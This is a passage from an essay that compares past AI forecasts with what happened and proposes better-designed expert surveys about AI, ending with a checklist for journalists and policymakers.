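Epoch AI concluded that the median forecasts for the five benchmarks were mostly right. That conclusion still holds, though a later correction raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent, which doubled the forecast's error on that benchmark. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24 percent on FrontierMath. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was too low even for the end of 2024. The overall median of 40 percent was nearly exact in large part because of people who answered later.

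Bad starting figures explain some of the misses. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35 percent, unaware that a government institute had measured 45 percent. Its revenue baseline of $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's figure from the previous August. Epoch AI calculated what respondents would have forecast from the correct baseline of about $6.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling gives only $19.2 billion, far short of the result, because revenue had grown almost fivefold.

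AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time.

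But OpenAI had rewritten its risk categories halfway through, in April 2025, and AI Digest said at the time that it would not be able to settle the question about weapons. Leaving that question out lowers the average to 0.14, a respectable score, while counting it makes the forecasts of risk ratings look no better than coin flips.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could be chance.

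### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress even more than AI experts had. He had also recorded his own forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 94 percent in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above most of the panel's forecasts, and AI reached 53 percent a year before that deadline.

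Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and when he forecast in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, so a tiny score can be a sign that AI will soon do well on a test. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

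AI progress still overtook forecasts by panels with more recent information. In spring 2026, all three groups on the LEAP panel expected the time horizon at 80 percent reliability to at least double from 1.5 hours by the end of the year. It had doubled before the Forecasting Research Institute closed the survey.

Not every forecast on Todd's list was too low. He may have overestimated the leading AI companies' revenue for the end of 2026, and he was right, like most forecasters, to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, and he has argued for years that AGI could come soon. However, benchmark forecasts were also too low in the 2022 tournament, whose questions he did not choose.

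### Promises that came too early

Overly optimistic claims are at least as easy to find. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17 percent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and AI Forecast Ledger cites research that projects a continuing shortage, which would be worse if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice.

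AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because AI did not displace radiologists. That is a fair verdict on his advice, but his forecast was about ability. Deciding whether deep learning did "better" by 2021 would require comparing diagnoses rather than counting jobs. A job can also survive when a machine does one part of it well, if the rest still needs a person.

*The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative website Townhall, reports that Hinton has admitted his mistake about radiologists. It concludes more broadly that AI "boosts productivity without eliminating jobs", but evidence from one occupation can't show that, since translators or programmers might fare very differently. The mistake is also weak evidence about Hinton's other warnings, which concern different events.

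In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. It had none in 2020. That October, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. A forecast of driverless taxis by 2020 therefore came true in a few suburbs, but not in the sense most people had in mind. Forecasters rarely specify how many cars in how many cities would be enough, so nobody can give a success rate for such forecasts.

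AI Forecast Ledger lists three more misses by the heads of AI companies. Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei that it would write 90 percent of code, and Altman that agents might join the workforce that year. Altman's forecast is the least clear miss because he wrote only that this might happen.

Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He found them slightly too optimistic, and says that anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The two findings are compatible, because AI Forecast Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd treats it as a small error. AI Forecast Ledger's rule is better for judging whether a company head is honest about dates, and Todd's is better for working out what is coming.

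*AI 2027*, a scenario that many people considered wild, somewhat overestimated the speed of events but underestimated the largest AI company's revenue. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed it described. It had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Longer-term predictions can hardly be tested yet. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* scores 18 predictions from a 2024 essay by Amodei, including the prevention of nearly all infectious disease and a doubling of the human lifespan. The average score was 18 out of 100 on 30 November 2026. The scores are the tracker's own judgement of how far the world has moved towards each goal, not a success rate. Amodei expected the medical advances five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so their deadlines have not passed.

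### Which way the errors run

Ten of the eleven scored benchmark forecasts were too low, although two of those were almost exact. Only the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. Four of the forecasts come from the 2022 tournament, five from the AI Digest survey and two from Todd's LEAP answers. This count is the closest available figure to an error rate, but it covers tests that organisers chose because they expected AI to improve on them, over a few years in which progress sped up. It may not hold for other abilities or for the next few years.

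Forecasts about real-world use have a more mixed record. Revenue beat nearly every forecast, but public concern about AI rose much less than the AI Digest respondents expected, and Hinton was wrong about radiologists' jobs. Revenue probably differs because it depends mainly on companies buying the technology, whereas replacing a radiologist also requires changes in law, hospitals and training. Too few of these forecasts have been settled to test that explanation.

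Company heads tended to predict dates that were too early, while survey respondents' dates tended to be too late. AI did eventually do most of the things either group was asked about, at least on tests.

The public has done worst wherever somebody compared it with experts or forecasters, but the results are too mixed to rank those two groups against each other. Specialists beat superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, though the two groups were equally accurate on the tournament as a whole, and experts did worse than forecasters in Steinhardt's contests. There is no error rate for the everyday capability claims that newspapers quote, because nobody has followed up a fixed sample of them.

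### What a sceptic can still claim

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) tries to separate the scepticism about AI that has failed from the kind that could still be right. He describes a "superintelligence perspective", which holds that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each of these claims combines a direction with a speed and a scale.

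Williams sympathises with what he calls responsible scepticism. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving fast. They don't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities it already has or announce that deep learning is about to stall. They dispute how quickly AI will improve itself, how evenly its abilities will develop and how fast society will change. One of their reasons is that changes as large and fast as proponents of the superintelligence perspective predict have never happened, so the evidence for such a change should be very strong.

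Williams thinks none of these reasons is decisive, so sceptics have to accept that the other side may be right, and governments should take that possibility seriously. Williams adds that even if the reasons are sound, they show only that the change will be slower or smaller than predicted.

The scored forecasts support part of Williams's argument and weaken another part. He cites the 2.3 percent chance that superforecasters gave AI of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 as evidence that the record favours the believers on capabilities. One event is weak evidence, but other benchmark forecasts were also too low. However, these forecasts were wrong about speed, which Williams says responsible sceptics can still contest. A sceptic in 2022 who agreed that AI would one day win Olympiad gold, but doubted that it would happen by 2025, would have been responsible by his standard and still wrong.

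Scepticism about the speed of social change has held up better. Forecasters correctly expected little effect on growth and employment so far, and the dates company heads predicted have been too early. In 2022, no individual forecaster could beat the rule that trends continue. Applied to current trends, that rule suggests rapid progress in test scores and slow economic change. If AI becomes able to do most kinds of work, the two trends cannot both continue for long, and past forecasts can't show which will break.

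Being right about direction is also worth less than Williams's title suggests. The State of AI team writes that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Someone who predicts that AI will eventually transform the economy can wait indefinitely to be proved right. Hinton may have been right about where radiology was heading, but his advice to stop training radiologists depended on his timing being right too.

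Williams argues that a transformation sceptics think unlikely could happen, and that they have no argument strong enough to rule it out. His point about what governments should consider does not depend on anyone's forecasting record. In 2022, specialists gave AI about a one in twelve chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. This happened, though their estimate may have been sensible on the evidence they had.

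## What a better survey of expert opinion would look like

Readers can check the specialists' 2022 forecast of an Olympiad gold medal because the Forecasting Research Institute named the contest, the medal and the deadline. The AAAI survey's question on scaling had no deadline and no list of the systems it covered, so its answers can't be checked in the same way. Existing surveys already contain remedies for such faults, and some take almost no effort to adopt.

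### Tasks in place of words

Respondents may interpret words like "reason", "understand" or "AGI" differently. An organiser can prevent much of this by naming a task, a pass mark and a date. For example, LEAP's fourth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked for the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. If the institute had asked when AI would "program well", the experts could have disputed for years whether their forecasts were wrong.

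A survey question based on a test score can be easy to check but measure little. A reader commented under the institute's post that the 33 percent was five problems out of 15, so a single lucky solution moves the score by almost seven points. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, warns that leading tests often stop being useful within two years, because AI systems reach the top scores or have already seen the questions in training. It recommends tests with new questions every month and secret questions under strict access controls. For a date as distant as 2040, organisers need to describe the work an AI system must do rather than name a test. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI does this by specifying the human standard, the share of tasks and the cost.

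Careful definitions don't remove every misunderstanding. METR and the institute ran a small pilot on whether automated AI research would triple the pace of progress. They defined tripling as a two-year period before 2029 in which "effective compute" grows as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Some participants' written reasons still suggested that they had read the terms differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped a LEAP question about AI in school lessons because so many people had misread it.

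Organisers can catch some of these problems before thousands of people answer. Grace has trial respondents explain aloud what they think each question means as they take the survey.

### Separate questions for now, this method and any method

To test a claim that AI "cannot" do a task, a better survey would ask experts three questions. Can any system available today do it? How likely is it that a system built by the current method will do it by a given year? How likely is it that an AI system built by any method will do it by that year?

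A better survey would ask what today's systems can do. Researchers can check the answers by testing the systems, and so learn how well informed the respondents are. If 40 percent of them say that no system can do a task that several systems do reliably, readers should be wary of the same people's forecasts. The survey could also test Henry Kautz's remark that perceptions lag a year or two behind the best systems.

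The two forecasts must also be consistent, because the probability of success by any method can't be lower than the probability of success by one particular method. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, ran similar checks on a survey of economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public. They wrote to respondents whose own forecasts conflicted and let them make corrections. The group results hardly changed, so the checks mainly help people who want to use the individual answers.

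### Random wordings

ESPAI asked about dates in two ways and got answers 17 years apart. AI Impacts could detect this only because it had randomly assigned respondents to one wording or the other. Answers to a survey with a single wording may depend just as much on that wording, but nobody can tell. Organisers should therefore ask every important question in at least two versions and publish the results of each.

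The price is precision. If *n* respondents are split at random into halves, and opinion is divided about evenly, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is roughly

1.96 ÷ √n.

If the AAAI survey's 475 respondents were split evenly between two wordings of a question, a difference of less than about 9 points could be due to chance. With 2,778 respondents, that threshold falls below 4 points. Small surveys should test two wordings only on the one or two questions that journalists are most likely to quote. Splitting the sample doesn't show which wording is right, so when the results differ, the survey should report the range between them.

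### A published list, and a comparison with those who stayed silent

Organisers should publish their rule for choosing whom to invite. ESPAI's organisers invited every author they could reach from six publication venues, so an outsider could rebuild most of the list. Karger and colleagues drew their economists from people who had written papers on AI and growth, speakers at conferences on AI, staff of the top 100 economics institutions and a group of well-known economists. They then looked up public information about everyone on the list, including those who never answered.

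The economists who took part were younger, less experienced, and more often male and European than the list as a whole. North Americans made up 35 percent of participants but 55 percent of the list, while Europeans made up 60 percent of participants and 41 percent of the list. Correcting for continent alone would mean counting each North American's answer 1.57 times (55 ÷ 35) and each European's 0.68 times (41 ÷ 60). Karger and colleagues weighted for both continent and years of experience, and most results barely changed. The largest changes were in long-term forecasts of the share of adults who work or look for work, and even these were well within the forecasts' uncertainty.

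Weighting can correct only for recorded differences between the experts who respond and those who don't. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3 percent) finished the survey. The other 97 percent probably include people who think forecasting AI is pointless, and weighting by age or continent won't recover their opinions. Grace's proposal to pay a sample of refusers much more is still the best test of how much this matters.

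Inviting experts by recommendation also weakens a list, because colleagues who recommend one another often share opinions. LEAP's organisers let invited experts suggest colleagues, which added 172 qualified people. Murphy and colleagues leave these 172 people out when they calculate what the panel should look like, but still count their answers in the results.

### The same people, and later a score

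Karger and colleagues' own work shows why it helps to survey the same people again. In February 2026, LEAP's panellists gave higher probabilities to rapid AI progress than Karger's respondents had given over the preceding months. Experts may have changed their minds during the winter, or the two groups may have held different views all along. LEAP's matched answers from 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem because the same people answered both times.

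One weakness of panels is that taking part changes their members. LEAP's panellists can compare their forecasts with other people's and will see how accurate their own were, so after two years they may forecast better than the colleagues they are supposed to represent. Organisers could measure this by adding new members each year and comparing their forecasts with those of existing members.

Murphy and colleagues also tie part of panellists' pay to accuracy, using a scoring rule that rewards people most for stating their real beliefs. They cite earlier research in which such rules produced more accurate forecasts than unpaid answers. They also hope to learn whether people who forecast well over a year or two hold distinctive views about 2040, though the 2022 tournament found no sign of this. Scores can still show whether a group keeps erring in one direction, which helps readers use its next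 forecast.

### Asking experts what their colleagues think

A second-order question asks people to predict how others will answer. In response to such questions in the 2022 survey of language researchers, respondents badly overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling. Organisers who publish both the predictions and the actual answers can correct such mistakes before reporters repeat them.

Asking respondents to predict each other's answers may also help to find out which side is right. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predicted. The method assumes that people who know a little-known fact also know that it is little known. Suppose an AI system has passed a certain test, but only 35 of 100 surveyed researchers have heard, and the other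 65 say that no system has passed. If the 100 researchers predict, on average, that fewer than 35 will say a system has passed, the method selects that answer, which is correct.

| Researchers | Their answer | Share they expect to say "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 35 who have heard the news | Yes | 30 percent |
| 65 who have not | No | 10 percent |

The average prediction is 0.35 × 30 + 0.65 × 10, or 17 percent, but the actual share is 35 percent. "Yes" loses the vote but is about twice as popular as predicted, so the rule correctly picks "yes".

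Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on subjects such as state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. MIT News reports that it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. It did worse when *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* tested it on forecasts of American football games. The rule picked 51.4 percent of winners, compared with 53.9 percent for a majority vote and 62 percent for a statistical model. Among participants with proven expertise, it was slightly ahead of the majority, at 60.2 percent to 59 percent. The test covered only 216 games, so gaps of one or two points mean little.

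The difference between these tests matters for AI because somebody knows the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody knows who will win on Sunday or when AGI will arrive. The rule would also have picked the wrong answer if the 35 researchers in the example had believed a false rumour, since the numbers would have been the same. The rule is also fragile when opinion is close. When language researchers were asked whether a model trained only on text could understand language, agreement was two points higher than they had predicted, so the rule picks "yes". Correcting for the overrepresentation of Americans in that survey would probably have reversed the result.

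It therefore seems sensible to use the rule on questions about present systems, where some respondents have information that others lack, and to publish the predicted share as a finding in itself on other questions. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* suggests also using respondents' predictions of others' answers to weight their own probabilities when nobody knows who has a good track record.

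A better survey would separate questions about how likely a scenario is from questions about how experts would judge it. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct LEAP's first report because it presented a predicted vote as a probability. Karger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that report, asked respondents which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, and again reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. The average economist's answer of 14 percent for rapid progress may therefore be partly a forecast of other people's opinions.

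### Delphi, group discussion and the Clark Center

Experts who answer alone can't learn from one another, but in an ordinary meeting the most senior or most confident person can sway everybody else. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Each expert answers privately. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and each expert may revise their answer. After two or more rounds, the organiser takes the median.

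In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on the Delphi method. It was more accurate than a simple average of independent answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. They found no consistent evidence that it outperformed other structured methods.

Delphi is an awkward way to measure consensus because it also creates it. In one of RAND's early exercises, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest at first, but only about twice the lowest after five rounds. Nobody has been able to check the answer. The experts may have learned from each other's reasons or merely drifted towards the middle. A report on a Delphi exercise should therefore include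 the spread of first-round estimates, and "experts agree" is misleading if they agreed only in the third round.

Some methods let people discuss the questions but keep their final answers private. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each person makes a private estimate, the group compares and debates the estimates, everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average those. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested it in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always better than individuals', and discussion improved both, partly by clarifying what the questions meant.

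Discussion has done less to resolve disagreements about AI. In a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is spent weeks examining each other's arguments. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, and neither side moved much. The discussion did show that the two sides had not simply misunderstood the question.

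The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly sends a statement about economic policy to a panel of prominent economists at leading American universities. Each economist agrees, disagrees or is uncertain, and rates their confidence from 1 to 10. Unlike Delphi, which keeps answers anonymous, the centre publishes every answer under the economist's name, often with a comment. It gives the totals both as a plain count and weighted by confidence. Karger and colleagues report that when the centre asked about AI, most of the panel agreed on the direction of its effect on productivity but were uncertain about the size.

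Weighting votes by confidence can reverse a survey's result. If six economists agree with a statement with confidence 3 and four disagree with confidence 8, the share in favour is 60 percent in a plain count but 36 percent (18 out of 50) in a weighted one. It isn't clear which method is more accurate. Confidence-weighted votes did slightly better than majority votes on football, but in the 2017 experiments they made about 4 percent more errors, judging by figures from MIT News.

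A similar panel for AI would let reporters see who holds each view and whether that person is a professor or a company employee. But publishing names might discourage unpopular answers, given the social pressure that some academics described to Field and colleagues. The panel could name the members who consent and list the other answers by type of employer.

### Do experts disagree, or is each one unsure?

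Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by how fundamentally respected analysts disagreed about the cold war. If experts differ that much, it is unclear what the word "expert" means. But a wide range of published forecasts can also come from experts who agree with each other and are all unsure. Organisers can separate the two if they collect a range from each expert as well as a best guess. Then

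total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts.

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Three hypothetical panels forecast the year of some event, each with a mean of 2040 and a total standard deviation of 10 years.

| Panel | Central forecasts | Standard deviation of each person's forecast | Variance within experts | Variance between experts |
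|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone says 2040 | 10 years | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | Half say 2030, half 2050 | 0 years | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | Half say 2032, half 2048 | 6 years | 36 | 64 |

In Panel 1, nobody knows the date, so a government should prepare for a wide range of dates. In Panel 2, at least half the experts are badly wrong, so it is worth finding out what each half knows that the other doesn't.

Murphy and colleagues found that 49 percent of the variance in LEAP's expert forecasts came from uncertainty within each expert and 51 percent from disagreement between them. Disagreement accounted for less of the variance among Karger and colleagues' economists, at about 16 percent for American economic growth around 2030 and 40 percent for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050. The two studies are hard to compare, because many of LEAP's questions were about AI itself, while the economists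 were shown decades of official statistics beside the question. Karger and colleagues suspect that those statistics may have kept forecasts too close to the past.

They also found that, in forecasts of economic growth around 2030, differences over what AI would do to the economy accounted for 16.1 percent of the total variance, while differences over how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3 percent. They present this as evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that forecasters disagree about AI rather than economics.

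Their own figures suggest a narrower reading. The median economist expected growth of 2.5 percent overall and 3.3 percent if AI progress was rapid. Since even rapid progress would add less than a percentage point, disagreement about whether it will happen can hardly change a growth forecast. The sample probably included few people who expect AI to multiply growth. Each scenario also combined software with robots, so two economists who accepted the same scenario may have pictured different machines.

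Conditional questions, which ask for a forecast on the assumption that something else happens, can show more directly where forecasters disagree. In METR's pilot, eight experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8 percent. When they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent. The two groups had mostly disagreed about whether AI would reach that level. For extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, the experts' medians were above 18 percent and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent, and assuming faster progress did not close the gap. With 18 participants, these results are only suggestive.

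Policymakers can easily misread a conditional forecast as a statement about causes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a party that may win an election because the economy is already bad. Its victory then predicts a bad economy without causing one. Similarly, experts might say that a catastrophe is more likely if governments restrict AI, because governments would probably act only after something alarming had happened.

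### The AAAI question, rewritten

A replacement for the AAAI survey's question about scaling would first define "current systems" as a dated list of named models, including reasoning models, and adopt the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of "AGI". Each respondent would then answer six questions.

| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Which of these ten tasks can at least one current system complete in nine attempts out of ten? | To check respondents' knowledge against a test |
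| How likely is it that, by the end of 2035, a system will meet the definition of AGI and differ from current systems only in size, data and computing power? | To measure belief in scaling alone |
| How likely is it that, by then, a system will meet the definition that is still mainly a neural network trained on data, whatever else developers have added? | To measure belief in the broader method |
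| How likely is it that any AI system will meet the definition by then? | To measure belief in AGI by that date |
| What share of respondents will give scaling alone less than a 50 percent chance? | To measure how united the field thinks it is |
| By the end of next year, how long a software task will the best public model complete 80 percent of the time, as METR measures it? | To produce a forecast that organisers can soon score |

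The three probabilities about AGI cannot fall from one row to the next. If one researcher answers 5, 40 and 60 percent and another answers 5, 6 and 7 percent, both would have ticked "very unlikely" in the AAAI survey and been counted in the 76 percent. But the first thinks AGI will probably exist by 2035 and the second thinks it almost certainly won't, so no headline about a "dead end" could describe them both.

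The organisers would put these questions to everyone they invited, or to a random half, rather than letting people choose their topics, as the AAAI survey did. They would give another random half the date questions in the opposite form, fixing the probabilities and asking for the years. A year later they would survey the same people again.

People would still disagree about what counts as scaling alone and what counts as a new method. The organisers could reduce these disputes by deciding in advance how to classify borderline changes, such as giving a model more time to think, and by naming the people who will rule on cases they did not foresee.

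### Cost, fatigue and the case for models or markets

Good surveys can be expensive. Karger and colleagues paid 147 experts $100 an hour for between five and ten hours each, for a total of between $73,500 and $147,000. ESPAI spent a similar amount on respondents in 2023, but got about a quarter of an hour from each of nearly 2,800 people. The shorter survey is better for learning how common an opinion is, and the longer one for learning the reasons behind it. The main expenses are paying respondents and tracing people who didn't answer. Defining terms, doing a trial run, randomizing the question wording and including a second-order question would add almost nothing to the cost of a survey like the AAAI's.

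Fatigue limits panels more than single surveys. The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each monthly survey, or almost nine hours a year. If busy people leave first, the panel gradually becomes a group of enthusiasts. Organisers can shorten each survey by giving each person a random selection of questions, as ESPAI does, and repeating only a few central questions for everyone.

A stronger objection is that AI experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, as Todd found. Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly because techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, he writes, top forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. But a survey can report what experts believe without endorsing it as a prediction. If a politician says that "scientists agree", the public needs to know whether they do, even if the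 scientists turn out to be wrong.

Some people prefer forecasts from statistical models or prediction markets to expert surveys. According to RAND's review, markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, earlier than ESPAI's estimate of 2047. Some of this gap comes from different definitions. RAND also found too few settled forecasts to show which method to trust, and it recommends independent checks on the influential models.

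Alexander reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but were still weak on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters did better than a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but not by a significant margin. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes AI models' estimates of catastrophic risks every week and presents them as a supplement to asking people.

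AI forecasts can't replace a survey for measuring whether experts agree, because they can suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) used a language model to simulate a panel of economic forecasters. The simulated panel was about as accurate as the human one, but its members hardly disagreed. The middle half of their forecasts usually lay within a range of 0.001 percentage points, while the human forecasts of that year's unemployment rate spread over 0.17 points.

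A better survey would publish expert forecasts alongside those from other sources. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this with expert medians, Metaculus community forecasts and forecasts from three AI forecasting companies. It has expert figures for only six events, which suggests that experts' time is much scarcer than computer time.

### A checklist for journalists and policymakers

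1. Find the exact question. Don't replace "plausible" with "fear", or "unlikely by scaling alone" with "dead end".
2. Give the date of the survey, and mention any major kind of AI system that has appeared since.
3. State who received an invitation, how many people responded and how many answered this particular question.
4. Report the spread as well as the middle. "A quarter said 30 percent or less and a quarter said 81 or more" fits in one sentence.
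5. Look for other wordings of the question in the same survey, and if the answers differ, print both.
6. Keep any condition next to the number. "2050, if it happens this century" is a different forecast from "2050".
7. When quoting one expert, ask what share of colleagues would agree, and compare the reply with a survey. Mention any financial stake.
8. Before commissioning a new forecast, work out whether any answer in the likely range would change the decision.
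9. Choose in advance the events that would change the plan. RAND's examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI that does more than half of AI research.

Following this list, a report of the AAAI result might read: "In a survey published in early 2025, 76 percent of those who answered, most of them academics, thought scaling up the AI methods of the time was unlikely to produce human-level AI. They were not asked about a date or new methods."
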